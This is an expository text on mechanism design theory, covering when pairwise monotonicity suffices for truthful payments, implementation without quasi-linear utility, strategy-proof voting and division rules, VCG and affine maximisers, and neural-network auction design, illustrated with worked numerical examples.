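Ten types form 45 pairs but more than a million cycles. A computer can still test a short list quickly by extending the routes one road at a time, as in the table. Proving that a rule passes for infinitely many types is harder. Archer and Kleinberg (2008), in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*, knew of only one case in the literature on computationally efficient mechanisms where someone had designed a truthful mechanism by enforcing the cycle condition directly. Researchers have therefore looked for settings where weak monotonicity is enough.

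The oldest of these settings has one good, or one measure of quality, and types that differ in a single number. Under the single-crossing condition, also called the Spence–Mirrlees condition, higher types always value an extra unit more. A rule then passes the pair test exactly when higher types never get less than lower types.

Single crossing makes longer cycles redundant. Take any cycle, let t be its highest type, and let s and r be the types before and after it. Going straight from s to r instead of through t changes the length of the trip by

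[v(t, y(t)) − v(r, y(t))] − [v(t, y(s)) − v(r, y(s))].

Since t is at least as high as r and gets at least as much as s, this change cannot be negative. We can therefore keep dropping the highest type from the trip without reducing its length, until only one type is left and the length is zero. The original trip's length was therefore at most zero. *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (2026) uses a similar induction, which also singles out the highest type, for insurance contracts that specify how much of a loss each customer bears.

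Without single crossing, a rule can pass the pair test and still have no payments that make it truthful, even in one dimension. Let q units be worth 50q + θq(q − θ)/2 to type θ, where θ is a whole number from 5 to 10, and let type θ get θ + 1 units. Higher types get more, and every pair passes. For types 5 and 10, for instance, the values of what they get add up to 920, against 895 if they swapped. Truthfulness requires that type 9 not gain by claiming to be type 10, that type 8 not gain by claiming to be type 9, and so on down to type 5. Together, these five constraints require type 5's utility to exceed type 10's by at least 140. But type 10 can claim to be type 5 and get only 135 less than type 5 does, so the difference can be at most 135, and no payments satisfy both requirements.

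A higher θ raises the value of another unit when q > θ and lowers it when q < θ, and the allocation in this example lies wholly in the first region. Araujo, Parra and Vieira (2026), in *Monotone Allocations without Single-Crossing*, study the general problem in which this effect can change sign. They are motivated by the case of a buyer who procures from a supplier of unknown size. Large suppliers have heavier overheads but cope better with congestion, so their marginal cost is higher at small quantities and lower at large ones. They find that the best contract may then jump over a range of quantities, and that the constraints that shape it link types that are far apart.

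### Many goods, finitely many outcomes

With several goods, types have no natural order from low to high, but the pair test can still be enough if the set of types is large. *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) shows that a deterministic rule with finitely many outcomes is implementable on a rich set of types if and only if it is weakly monotone. A set of types is rich if it contains every list of non-negative values that respects a given ranking of outcomes, for instance that a bundle is never worth less than a part of it.

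The proof constructs the prices by comparing every outcome with one reference outcome that no other outcome always beats. Among the types that get the reference outcome, one prefers it to outcome k by the smallest margin, and the price of k is set below the price of the reference outcome by exactly that margin. If some type preferred another outcome to its own at these prices, slightly raising its value for its own outcome and raising its value for the reference outcome by a suitable larger amount would give a new type. The prices rule out both of these outcomes for the new type, so the rule must give it an outcome whose value has not changed. The agent would then value its former outcome more but no longer get it, which violates weak monotonicity. The argument requires the new type to be possible, which a rich set of types guarantees.

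The second theorem of Bikhchandani and colleagues covers auctions of identical units in which the value of each extra unit has an upper limit, including cases where each unit is worth less than the one before. The price of the third unit, for example, is essentially the lowest value that any type receiving three units places on the third.

Saks and Yu proved a more general result in 2005. If there are finitely many outcomes and each type is a list of values, one per outcome, then weak monotonicity on any convex set of types is enough for truthful prices to exist. The café's three types do not form a convex set, because any convex set containing them also contains their average, a type M who values every pastry at 1.67 euros. If M gets a, then M and C fail the pair test, because C gains 1 euro by swapping and M loses nothing. If M gets b, then M and A fail, and if M gets c, then M and B fail.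 The rule therefore fails the pair test once M is included, whereas with only the three original types it failed only on the three-cycle.

Connecting the types isn't enough to make the pairwise test sufficient. Bikhchandani and colleagues extend a similar example with three types to all mixtures of any two of them, so that the set of types is the outline of a triangle. In the café, the owner would give b to every mixture of A and B, c to every mixture of B and C, and a to every mixture of C and A. Every pair of types still passes the test, but there are still no prices that make the rule truthful for the three corners.

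The number of outcomes also matters. If the owner may use lotteries, he can give M an equal chance of each pastry, and M then passes the pair test with A, B and C. He can also give every mixture of the three types the same mixture of the three pastries, so that a type that is half A and half B gets an even chance of a or b. Every pair in the filled triangle then passes, but the corners fail as before. Saks and Yu's theorem doesn't apply here because the rule uses infinitely many different lotteries. The lamp-and-vase rule with the asymmetric probabilities falls outside their theorem for the same reason.

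One reason the theorem holds is that the difference in value between any two outcomes changes at a constant rate along the line between two types in a convex set, so the types on that line behave as in the one-dimensional case. Berger, Müller and Naeemi proved in *Characterizing Implementable Allocation Rules in Multi-dimensional Environments* (2017) that with finitely many outcomes and values that vary continuously with the type, a rule is implementable on a convex set if it is implementable on every one-dimensional subset. *Convex Choice* (2024) uses their theorem to extend the pair test to values that are not linear in the type, as long as the difference in value between any two outcomes moves in one direction along every line.

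The borders between regions of types give another reason. Suppose some types get a, others b and others c. Weak monotonicity implies that all types on the border between the first two regions value a above b by the same amount, and the difference in price must equal this amount. The other two borders likewise fix the price differences between b and c and between c and a. If the three regions meet at a point, the type at that point has all three value differences. These are differences between its values for a, b and c, so they add up to zero. The price differences therefore add up to zero too, and one set of prices can produce all three.

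### Infinitely many outcomes

Archer and Kleinberg replace the cycle condition with two local ones, for any convex set of types and any number of outcomes. The rule must pass the pair test for types close to each other, and it must have no vortices. A rule has no vortices if a buyer's utility, changing at the rate set by the allocation, returns to its starting value after a trip around the edges of any small triangle of types. In the earlier example, utility changed by 100 euros around the whole square of lamp and vase values.

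It is enough to check triangles, even if types have infinitely many dimensions. Each triangle lies in a plane, so a rule is implementable on a convex set if it is implementable on every two-dimensional slice. A rule on a convex set is also implementable if it is implementable in some neighbourhood of each type. *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?* (Carroll 2011) shows that checking nearby types is also enough for several sets of preferences without money. Local checks can fail if the set of types is not convex. In the example with types 5 to 10, payments exist that stop every type from imitating its neighbours, but not from imitating more distant types.

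Archer and Kleinberg also show that if a convex set divides into well-behaved regions and a rule is truthful within each, the designer only has to check the pair test along the borders to show that the whole rule is truthful. They suggest that this could help with algorithms that branch on different cases, since each branch often follows a simple rule.

### Sets with holes

*Monotonicity and Implementability* (Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, 2010) determines when the theorem of Saks and Yu holds for sets of types that are not convex, for rules that may use finitely many different lotteries. Adding the same amount to a type's value for every outcome does not change its preferences, so the paper treats types that differ only in this way as one. If the resulting set has two or more dimensions, weak monotonicity is enough for every such rule if and only if the set is convex once its limit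 points are added. In one dimension, weak monotonicity is always enough. The *Supplement to "Monotonicity and Implementability"* (2010) proves the "if" direction.

For the converse, they construct a failing rule. They remove the inside of a triangle from a plane of types and extend each side in one direction, like the blades of a pinwheel, so that the three lines divide the rest of the plane into three regions, each with its own outcome. Every pair of types passes the pairwise condition. But the triangle keeps the three borders from meeting at a point, and the price differences that the borders fix do not add up to zero. Any three types, one on each border, form a cycle that fails, by an amount that depends on the triangle and not on how far away the types are.

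For an arbitrary set with a gap, the proof fits such a triangle into the gap so that three existing types lie on the extensions of its sides. The café's types are three separate points in a plane with an empty triangle between them, and Ashlagi and colleagues show that for such a set some weakly monotone rule cannot be given truthful prices. In three or more dimensions, a set can have a gap without a hole that a loop could go round, as the surface of a ball does. For such sets the construction uses a prism and more outcomes.

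The theorem does not imply that every rule on such a set fails, and rules without lotteries may do better. Economists often assume that a buyer's goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces the demand for another. The set of such preferences is not convex. Suppose one customer would pay 2 euros for tea or coffee but nothing extra for both, and 2 euros for cake. Another would pay 2 euros for tea, and 2 euros for coffee or cake but nothing extra for both. Each treats the goods as gross substitutes. A customer whose values are the average of theirs values tea and cake together at 4 euros, coffee alone at 2, and either coffee and tea or coffee and cake at 3. At prices of 0.20 for tea, 0.50 for coffee and 1.20 for cake, he buys tea and cake. If the price of tea rises to 1.80, he buys only coffee, so a higher price for tea has reduced his demand for cake.

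Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021), in *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, proved that weak monotonicity is nevertheless enough on the set of all gross-substitutes preferences, provided the rule doesn't use lotteries. Their general theorem requires a finite number of outcomes and three other conditions. The set of types must be simply connected, meaning that it is in one piece and any loop in it can be shrunk to a point. The region of types that get a given outcome, together with its border, must also be in one piece. The gain from imitating a distant type must never exceed the sum of the gains along some chain of neighbouring regions. This last condition fails in the café example, where no two regions touch.

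For some sets of types, checking pairs is not enough, but checking every cycle is unnecessary. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy report a result by Mishra and Roy for agents with dichotomous preferences, who find each outcome either acceptable or not. For these agents, checking cycles of three types is enough.

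## What remains when utility is not linear in money, or there is no money?

The taxation principle requires only that an agent can rank its result against the others it could get. The rule that each outcome has a single price requires only that people would rather pay less. Rochet's cycle condition requires every type's utility to fall by exactly one for each euro it pays, because the condition sums the gains of different types and the payments would not cancel otherwise. The convexity of U also requires utility to be linear in the type.

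Suppose the buyer of Erika's piano has 1,000 euros and is either a dealer or a musician. A dealer can resell the piano for 450 euros, and his utility is the money he ends up with. A musician's utility is the money she has left, doubled if she owns the piano. If Erika charges every visitor an entrance fee, the musician has less money to double, so she will pay less for the piano.

| Entrance fee | Most the musician would pay | Most the dealer would pay |
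|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 450 |
| 100 | 450 | 450 |
| 200 | 400 | 450 |

With no fee, Erika can sell to the musician and not the dealer by setting any price between 450 and 500 euros. With a fee of 200 euros, every price that attracts the musician also attracts the dealer. If both had quasi-linear utility, the fee would not affect who buys.

The musician also cares whether she pays in both outcomes or only when she gets the piano. If she has an even chance of the piano and pays 250 euros either way, her average utility is ½ × 1,500 + ½ × 750 = 1,125. If she instead pays 500 euros only when she gets the piano, her average utility is 1,000. Both lotteries cost 250 euros on average, and the dealer is indifferent between them. A menu for buyers like the musician, or for buyers who dislike risk, must therefore list complete lotteries over outcomes and payments instead of chances and average payments.

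### Price lists and utility profiles

Departures from linear utility in money are hard to ignore when sums are large, as in income taxation and insurance. In *The Implementation Duality*, Nöldeke and Samuelson (2018) study which results still hold without quasi-linearity. They use two maps. The first turns a price list into a utility profile, which gives each type's utility from its best option on the list. The second turns a utility profile into a price list, setting the price of each outcome at the most that any type could pay for it and still get its utility in the profile.

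Suppose Erika charges no fee and asks 700 euros for the piano. Nobody buys, and both types have a utility of 1,000. At this utility profile, the musician could pay up to 500 for the piano and the dealer up to 450, so the second map sets the price at 500. The musician is now indifferent between buying and not buying, and both types still have a utility of 1,000. Another round trip leaves the price at 500.

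Write Φ(v) for the utility profile that a price list v induces and Ψ(u) for the price list that a utility profile u induces. Then

u ≥ Φ(v) if and only if v ≥ Ψ(u),

where ≥ means at least as high for every type or every outcome. Both inequalities hold exactly when no type could beat its utility in u by buying something from the list v. Mathematicians call two maps with this property a Galois connection. It follows that higher prices never raise anyone's utility, that a round trip never raises a price, and that a second round trip changes nothing. Price lists that survive a round trip therefore correspond one to one with utility profiles that do. With quasi-linear utility, the two maps become a general form of the convex conjugate, which gave the price of a quarter chance of the piano.

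The same maps describe matching markets, with the utility each seller demands from a partner in place of the price of an outcome. Nöldeke and Samuelson show that a truthful mechanism can implement an allocation rule if and only if some price list and utility profile induce each other and make each type's assigned outcome one of its best options.

A rule is strongly implementable if the designer can choose any one type, fix any utility for it, and still find payments that implement the rule. With quasi-linear utility, every implementable rule has this property, because adding the same amount to all prices changes nobody's choice. Selling only to the musician is implementable but not strongly implementable, since it works only if the entrance fee is at most 100 euros.

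This difference affects participation. A seller facing quasi-linear buyers can raise all prices together until some type is indifferent to staying away. Suppose the dealer can resell the piano for 550 euros, and Erika badly wants it to go to a musician. She must first give every visitor 100 euros, because only then would the musician pay 550. Both types end up with a utility of 1,100, compared with 1,000 if they stayed away. Nöldeke and Samuelson show that a designer's best contract can likewise leave every type strictly better off than staying away. This cannot happen if all implementable rules are strongly implementable, or if the designer cares only about outcomes and payments, not about who gets which outcome.

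### Cycles without sums

The same allocation rule can be truthful at some utility levels and not at others, so the rule alone is not enough to test for truthfulness. *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (Tian and Hu, 2024) gives a test that starts from the utility of a single type.

If Erika charges no entrance fee, the dealer who can resell for 450 buys nothing and keeps his 1,000 euros. The musician could also keep 1,000 by claiming to be a dealer, so an honest report must leave her at least as well off. The piano can therefore cost her at most 500. At that price, a dealer who claims to be a musician ends up with 1,000 − 500 + 450 = 950, which is less than he started with, so the cycle passes the test.

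With a fee of 200, the dealer has 800. The musician must then have a utility of at least 800, so she can pay at most 600 in total. A dealer who claims to be a musician now has 1,000 − 600 + 450 = 850, which is more than 800, so the cycle fails.

In general, we can fix a utility for one type and follow any cycle of types back to it. At each step, we calculate what the next type would get by imitating the previous one, and take this as the next type's utility from reporting honestly. Tian and Hu call a rule cyclically monotone if, for some starting type and utility, no cycle leaves the starting type with more than its original utility. They prove that a rule is implementable if and only if it is cyclically monotone, and strongly implementable if and only if no cycle does so for any starting type and utility.

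With quasi-linear utility, each step adds a fixed number of euros, so the starting utility cancels and the test becomes Rochet's condition on sums. The proof of sufficiency resembles his. Each type gets the highest utility that any chain of false reports leading to the starting type would give it, just as the longest routes determined utilities before. The resulting payments are the highest that make the rule truthful, given the chosen starting utility.

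Tian and Hu borrow one assumption from *Mechanism design without quasilinearity* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2020). If a type can reach some level of utility with one outcome and some payment, it must be able to reach the same level with any other outcome and some payment. A patient who would pay any sum for a medicine violates this, because no price would make buying the medicine as bad as going without it. Kazumura and colleagues point out that an earlier extension of Rochet's condition, by Kos and Messner (2013), is necessary for truthfulness but not sufficient.

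Without quasi-linearity, single crossing means that if a lower type prefers more of the good at one price to less at another, so does every higher type. The musician and the dealer cannot be ranked, because the musician would pay more for the piano when there is no fee and the dealer would pay more when the fee is 200. A group of musicians can be ranked if the piano multiplies their remaining money by different factors. With factors of 1.5, 2 and 4, they would pay a third, a half and three quarters of their money, so a fee doesn't change the order as long as it leaves them some money.

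Under the assumption about compensation, Tian and Hu prove that single crossing holds if and only if every rule that gives higher types more is strongly implementable. If single crossing holds strictly and any two outcomes can be ranked, only these rules are implementable. Nöldeke and Samuelson had proved this second result for continuous utility, with types and outcomes that fill intervals. Tian and Hu require neither continuity nor intervals.

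Their first result also allows outcomes that are only partly ranked. For example, a seller of information may have two market reports, neither more informative than the other. Giving higher types more informative reports is implementable if higher types value every report more and gain more from extra information, and if the benefit of a more valuable report grows with both its value and the payment.

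### Rules that allow only one set of payments

With quasi-linear utility, a mechanism can have one price per outcome and a weakly monotone allocation rule and still not be truthful. The auction without payments is one example. For another, suppose Erika charges 400 euros for the piano but sells it only to buyers who say they would pay at least 480. A buyer who would pay 470 then gains by claiming 480.

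Kazumura and colleagues use a stronger test that takes the actual prices into account. Suppose a dealer can resell the piano for 490 euros and a musician has 940 euros. Starting without the piano, the dealer would pay up to 490 euros and the musician up to 470, so Erika sells only to the dealer. Now suppose instead that each has bought the piano for 400 euros. The dealer would undo the sale if Erika returned his 400 euros and gave him another 90. The musician has a utility of 2 × 540 = 1,080 with the piano, so Erika would have to give her 140 euros on top of the refund. By this measure, the musician wants the piano more than the dealer does, so a rule that sells only to the dealer fails the test. If the price and the threshold are equal, the two comparisons always agree about who should buy.

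With finitely many outcomes and no lotteries, Kazumura and colleagues prove that a mechanism is truthful if and only if each outcome has one price and every pair of types passes the test in both directions. The theorem requires a rich set of types. If the outcomes are ranked from worst to best, one such set contains all types whose willingness to pay for a better outcome rises with their wealth. Another contains only preferences arbitrarily close to quasi-linear, as long as it contains enough of them. The set of quasi-linear preferences is not rich, because the comparisons from the two sides never disagree for those preferences.

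On rich sets, an implementable rule also has only one set of payments, whereas with quasi-linear utility the payments are unique only up to a constant. Suppose the buyers include dealers with every resale value and musicians with every amount of money. Erika cannot change the difference between the price of the piano and the price of nothing without changing which dealers buy. If she raised both prices by the same amount, some musicians would stop buying. So she cannot change either price without changing who gets the piano.

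Kazumura and colleagues also show that for any truthful mechanism that nobody would refuse, there is another in which getting nothing is free and every type pays at least as much. A seller who cares only about revenue therefore loses nothing by making the outside option free. With quasi-linear utility, she could do this by raising all prices by the same amount, but in general she may have to change who gets what. For a single object sold without lotteries, the best mechanism is still a posted price. To set it, the seller only needs to know how much buyers would pay if their alternative were to get nothing for free.

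### Budgets that hold on average

These results exclude strict spending limits, since a buyer with such a limit treats any payment above it as infinitely bad. Online advertisers often have a looser constraint, such as an average daily budget or a minimum average return on spending. *Characterization of Incentive Compatibility of an Ex-Ante Constrained Player* (Ni and Tang, 2022) studies a player whose constraint needs to hold only on average over her types. An advertiser's type might be her value for the current visitor to a website. She can plan her reports for all visitors together, overstating her value for some and understating it for others to stay within her budget.

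Suppose she wants as much value as possible and may spend at most 3 euros per visitor on average. Half of the visitors are worth 24 euros to her and half are worth 12. A top slot costs 5 euros and brings a visitor's full value, while a side slot costs 1 euro and brings half. The table scores each option by its value minus twice its price.

| Visitor's value | Nothing, for 0 | Side slot, for 1 | Top slot, for 5 |
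|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the platform chooses the option with the highest score, she gets the top slot for the more valuable visitors and the side slot for the others, and she spends exactly 3 euros on average. No other plan has a higher average score, so no plan that spends 3 euros or less can bring her more value. She could get the top slot for one visitor worth 12 by claiming that the visitor is worth 24, but this would put her over budget unless she gave up at least as much value elsewhere.

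Ni and Tang prove that, under mild technical conditions and with one exception, such a player has no reason to lie if and only if there are a fixed price list and a constant, here 2, such that almost every type gets the option with the highest sum of utility and the constant times its contribution to the constraint. The constant is zero unless honest reports use up the constraint exactly. The exception is a case in which honest reports use up the constraint and no other report could contribute more to it. In that case, ties go to the option with the higher utility.

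Advertising platforms offer automatic bidding, in which software bids for an advertiser who has set a budget or a target return. In the example, the software would bid half of each visitor's value in an auction that is truthful for quasi-linear bidders. For a target return, it would again combine value and payment with fixed weights. Truthfulness now depends on how common each type is, unlike in the ordinary taxation principle. If three quarters of the visitors were worth 24 euros, honest reports would cost 4 euros on average, and the software would have to give payment more weight.

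### Option sets

Without money, a voter's menu is the set of outcomes she can bring about, which voting theorists call her option set. Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg used option sets in 1990 to extend Gibbard's impossibility theorem to voters with continuous preferences, who regard very similar outcomes as almost equally good.

Option sets give a short proof of the theorem for two voters and three outcomes. Suppose Erika and Peter vote on a, b and c, any ranking is possible, and the rule chooses an outcome whenever both rank it first. Fix a ballot on which Erika ranks a first. Peter's menu contains a, because he could rank it first too. Suppose the menu also contains b but not c.

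If Erika's ranking is a, c, b and Peter's is c, b, a, then the result is b. Erika could have got c, which she prefers, by ranking it first. Her ranking must therefore be a, b, c. Now consider the menu that Peter would face if she swapped b and c on her ballot. It must contain b, because otherwise the swap would get her a instead of b when Peter's ranking is b, a, c. By the first argument, it must then also contain c. But then, if Erika's true ranking is a, c, b and Peter's is c, a, b, the result is c, and she could get a by voting a, b, c.

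Peter's menu therefore contains either a alone or all three outcomes. Similar comparisons show that his menu cannot contain one outcome for some of Erika's ballots and all three for others, so one of the two voters must be a dictator.

Strategy-proof rules can do more if preferences are restricted. In a 1991 paper on voting by committees, Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou studied a club that elects any number of new members, and assumed that a voter's opinion of one candidate doesn't depend on who else is elected. Suppose three voters decide on each candidate by majority. Two of them both support A, neither supports B, exactly one supports C, and exactly one supports D. The third voter's menu is then A alone, A with C, A with D, or A with both. She gets the best of these by voting for exactly the candidates she likes. Without that assumption, she might want D only if B is also elected,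 and otherwise prefer C. Voting for her favourite group, B and D, would then elect A and D, although she would prefer A and C, which is also on her menu.

Barberà and his colleagues proved that a rule that can elect any group is strategy-proof for such voters if and only if it decides on each candidate separately, based on which voters support that candidate. The supporters needed may differ between candidates, but extra support must never hurt a candidate.

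### The median voter's menu

Suppose three people vote on the size of a budget, in millions, and the median vote wins. Each voter has single-peaked preferences, meaning that they have an ideal budget and like budgets less the further they are from it on either side. If the other two voters report ideals of 2 and 8, the third voter's menu is every number from 2 to 8. Reporting an ideal of 5 gives 5, reporting 1 gives 2, and reporting 9 gives 8. In each case, a truthful report gives the voter the best option on the menu.

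Unless the voter's ideal is itself available, all the options lie on the same side of it, so the argument doesn't depend on how the voter compares numbers on opposite sides. It does require a single peak, because a voter who likes 1 best but would rather have 8 than 2 would do better to report 9 than 1.

The average of the three reports fails the menu test. If reports must lie between 0 and 10 and the first two sum to 10, the third voter's menu runs from about 3.3 to 6.7. If that voter's ideal is 6, reporting 6 gives an outcome of about 5.3, while reporting 8 gives exactly 6.

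### Dividing a fixed total

The same idea applies when each person cares only about her own share. Suppose three colleagues must divide 12 hours of work, and their ideal shares are 2, 5 and 9 hours. These add up to 16, so the uniform rule caps each share at 5 hours, giving them 2, 5 and 5. If the ideals added up to less than 12, the rule would set a common minimum instead.

If the other two colleagues report 2 and 9 hours, the uniform rule gives the third 1 hour if she asks for none and 5 if she asks for 12, and she can get any share in between by asking for it. Her menu is the interval from 1 to 5, so her share is the median of 1, 5 and her ideal. Novikov lists the uniform rule as the Western counterpart of a serial procedure for allocating resources in Burkov's school.

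*Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* studies a generalisation, the uniform-gains rule, for cases where the shares must also satisfy joint limits that treat everyone alike. The rule starts from equal shares and moves everyone towards their ideals as evenly as the limits allow. For instance, four partners with ideals of 10, 15, 35 and 40 might divide 100 shares in a firm where no two may hold more than 66 together. An allocation of 17, 17, 30 and 36 is efficient even though the first two get more than they want and the last two get less. The last two together hold 66, so neither can gain unless the other loses.

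The work proves that uniform gains is the only efficient, symmetric and strategy-proof rule if each person's share depends on her own report only through her ideal share. The proof uses menus to compare uniform gains with any other rule assumed to have these properties. When everyone's reported ideal is either the smallest or the largest possible share, efficiency, symmetry and the fixed total allow only one allocation, so the two rules agree.

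Suppose one person now reports an ideal in between. The ends of her menu are the shares she would get by asking for the least and the most, and the rules already agree on these. Her share must be the median of the two ends and her ideal, so the rules agree on her share too. Symmetry, the fixed total and efficiency then determine everyone else's share. Repeating this step for one person after another covers all possible reports when the set of feasible divisions is bounded, and a separate argument covers the unbounded case.

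If a share may depend on the whole reported ranking, a menu can have gaps, and the median formula may fail. The menu's ends still determine the share of anyone whose ideal lies at or beyond them. Suppose uniform gains and the other rule agree whenever at least one person asks for an extreme share. When nobody does, uniform gains still gives each person her ideal if it lies strictly between the ends of her menu. If the other rule gave one of these people a different share, switching to uniform gains would help her and hurt nobody, so the other rule would be inefficient.

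Without the median formula, agreement is harder to prove when some people ask for extreme shares. The work proves it for two to six people and bounded sets of feasible divisions. For seven or more people, it is an open question whether efficiency, symmetry and strategy-proofness alone single out uniform gains.

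## What changes when several agents' menus must fit together?

The uniform rule gives each colleague the best share on her own menu, and the three shares always add up to 12 hours. Giving each person the best option on her own menu doesn't guarantee that the choices fit together. Suppose Erika has one lamp and offers it to both Peter and Anna for 5 euros. If the lamp is worth 6 euros to Peter and 8 to Anna, both accept, but Erika can supply only one of them.

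With several agents, the designer must therefore also be able to choose, for every combination of reports, a best option from each agent's menu so that the chosen options are feasible together. Tonghan Wang, Yanchen Jiang and David Parkes call this condition menu compatibility. The designer can make the menus fit because each may depend on the other agents' reports. The table compares four ways to sell the lamp.

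| Values (Peter, Anna) | 5 euros to each | 5 euros, Peter first | Second-price auction | Second-price auction, minimum 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | Peter pays 5 | Peter pays 5 | Peter pays 3 | Peter pays 5 |
| (6, 8) | both accept | Peter pays 5 | Anna pays 6 | Anna pays 6 |
| (4, 3) | nobody buys | nobody buys | Peter pays 3 | nobody buys |

If Peter chooses first, Anna's menu contains the lamp only when he turns it down. The menus then fit together, but Peter gets the lamp even when Anna values it more. In the second-price auction, each buyer's price is the other's report, so only the buyer with the higher value wants the lamp at the price offered. If both report 6, each is indifferent between buying the lamp for 6 and going without it. Erika can give it to either of them but not to both, so she has to break the two buyers' ties together.

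### Prices that equal the loss to others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each agent the loss it causes the others, makes the menus fit for any number of agents and goods. For an allocation a, which says what everyone gets, let Rᵢ(a) be the total value that the agents other than i report for it. The price of bundle S on agent i's menu is

pᵢ(S) = [highest Rᵢ(a) over all allocations] − [highest Rᵢ(a) over allocations that give S to i].

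Agent i's gain from S is then

vᵢ(S) − pᵢ(S) = [highest total value of any allocation that gives S to i] − [highest Rᵢ(a) over all allocations].

The last term doesn't depend on i's report or choice, so S is a best option for agent i exactly when it is i's part of an allocation with the highest total value. Since this holds for every agent, any one such allocation gives each of them a best option from its own menu, and the menus fit together.

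Suppose Erika sells a lamp and a vase. Peter values the lamp at 6 euros, the vase at 2 and both at 8. Anna values the lamp at 4, the vase at 3 and both at 7. Ben wants only the pair, which is worth 8 to him. The total value is highest, at 9, when Peter gets the lamp and Anna gets the vase.

| Bidder | Lamp | Vase | Both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 5 | 4 | 8 | lamp, for a gain of 1 |
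| Anna | 6 | 2 | 8 | vase, for a gain of 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 9 | nothing |

Without Peter, the best use of the goods would be to give both to Ben, for a value of 8. If Peter takes the lamp, the best use of the vase is to give it to Anna, for a value of 3. Peter's price for the lamp is therefore 5, the value the others lose. The three bidders choose separately from three different price lists, and their choices use each good exactly once.

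Erika earns 5 + 2 = 7 euros here, although Ben would have paid up to 8 for the pair. The mechanism maximises the total value, not the seller's revenue.

### Weights and constants

An affine maximiser changes the total that the mechanism maximises. The designer fixes a positive weight wᵢ for each agent and a constant c(a) for each allocation before seeing any reports, and then chooses the allocation with the highest value of

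w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + c(a).

The prices are the same differences as before, except that the others' total now includes the weights and constants, and the result is divided by wᵢ to convert it back into euros. The same proof shows that the menus fit, because wᵢ times agent i's gain is again the quantity the mechanism maximises minus a term that i can't influence.

If Erika gives a constant of 5 to keeping her lamp, she gets the second-price auction with a minimum price of 5. If she gives Anna a weight of 2, Anna's report of 6 beats Peter's 8, and Anna pays 4, the lowest report that would still have won.

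Constants can also raise revenue in the sale of the lamp and the vase. Suppose Erika adds 0.90 to the allocation that gives Ben both goods. That allocation now scores 8.90, which is less than 9, so Peter still gets the lamp and Anna the vase. Both pay more, because if either were absent, the highest score would now be 8.90 instead of 8. Peter pays 8.90 − 3 = 5.90 and Anna pays 8.90 − 6 = 2.90, so Erika earns 8.80 instead of 7. But she must choose the constant in advance, and it may change who wins. If the pair were worth 8.50 to Ben, he would win and pay 8.10, even though Peter and Anna together value the goods at 9.

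Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that in one important setting there are no other truthful mechanisms. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2018) states his theorem as follows. There are finitely many alternatives, at least three, and utility is quasi-linear. Each agent may place any value on each alternative, and the rule chooses each alternative for some combination of types. If such a rule is implementable in dominant strategies, then it is an affine maximiser for some constants and some non-negative weights, at least one of them positive. The theorem corresponds to Gibbard's result on voting, except that money allows a compromise between the agents, while Gibbard's theorem allows only a dictator.

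The result requires at least three alternatives. With two, a majority vote is truthful without payments but isn't an affine maximiser, because it ignores how strongly people feel.

Mishra and Sen reproduce an example showing that the requirement of unrestricted values matters too. Two agents value three alternatives a, b and c at numbers between 0 and 1. The rule subtracts 1.5 from the total value of a and picks the alternative with the highest total, except that it always picks c if the first agent values c at least 0.5 more than b. Suppose the first agent values b at 0.2 and c at 0.8, and the second values them at 0.9 and 0.1. The total is higher for b, but the rule picks c. The second agent has no reason to lie, since his menu contains only c. On the first agent's menu, c never costs over 0.5 more than b, however much the second agent prefers b. The rule is truthful, but no fixed weights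 and constants reproduce it. The example depends on the bounds, because if the second agent could value a at 10, he could make the rule choose a.

Mishra and Sen prove that bounded values don't cause this problem for a truthful rule that treats all alternatives alike. If each agent's values can be anything within an open interval, such a rule must maximise a weighted total of the agents' values. Their theorem doesn't apply to the example because the rule there handicaps alternative a.

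In an auction, each alternative is a complete allocation, and Roberts' theorem requires that Peter could place any value on each one. For example, he must be able to prefer Anna getting the vase to Ben getting it, even when he gets nothing himself. Ordinary bidders care only about their own bundles, value an empty bundle at zero and never mind getting more, so the theorem does not apply to such auctions, as Curry and colleagues point out. They add that, for many settings, earlier research found that rules meeting some further natural conditions must be almost affine maximisers.

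Even with one lamp, some truthful auctions aren't affine maximisers. Suppose Anna reports A and Peter reports P, and Erika offers Peter the lamp for A²/10 and Anna the lamp for √(10P). If Anna reports 5 and Peter 4, Peter's price is 2.50 and Anna's is 6.32, so Peter buys and Anna doesn't. The menus always fit because P > A²/10 is the same condition as √(10P) > A, so Peter wants the lamp exactly when Anna doesn't, apart from ties. The border between the reports where Peter wins and those where Anna wins is a curve, whereas an affine maximiser would need a straight line. Myerson's revenue-maximising auction for one object can also have curved borders when the bidders' values have different distributions.

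### Learning menus that fit

Economists have no general formula for the truthful auction that maximizes revenue when there are several goods and several bidders. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) cites only one solved case, with two goods that each have one of two possible values to each bidder. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to find high-revenue auctions from simulated bids.

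One of these systems, Paul Dütting and colleagues' RegretNet, turns all the bids directly into an allocation and payments. During training, the researchers penalise regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. The trained auctions have low but nonzero regret, so they are only approximately truthful.

GemNet (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) is truthful by construction because it applies the taxation principle directly. For each bidder, a network uses only the other bidders' reports to produce a menu. Each option sets a price and the bidder's chance of getting each good. The bidder then gets the option that is best according to its own report.

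The menus may not fit together, however, because the networks produce each one without knowing what that bidder will choose. Training therefore rewards revenue and adds a penalty when simulated bidders' choices would together allocate more than one unit of a good. This makes conflicts rare but doesn't exclude them. Suppose the network has learned to charge each of two bidders 0.75 for a single lamp when the other reports 0.80. If both value the lamp at 0.80, both will choose to buy it.

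After training, GemNet removes the remaining conflicts by changing prices. It covers the space of possible values with a grid and solves mixed-integer linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints and some whole-number variables) to find prices at which the bidders' best options fit together at every grid point. In the example, one solution is to raise the price for at least one of the two bidders above 0.80.

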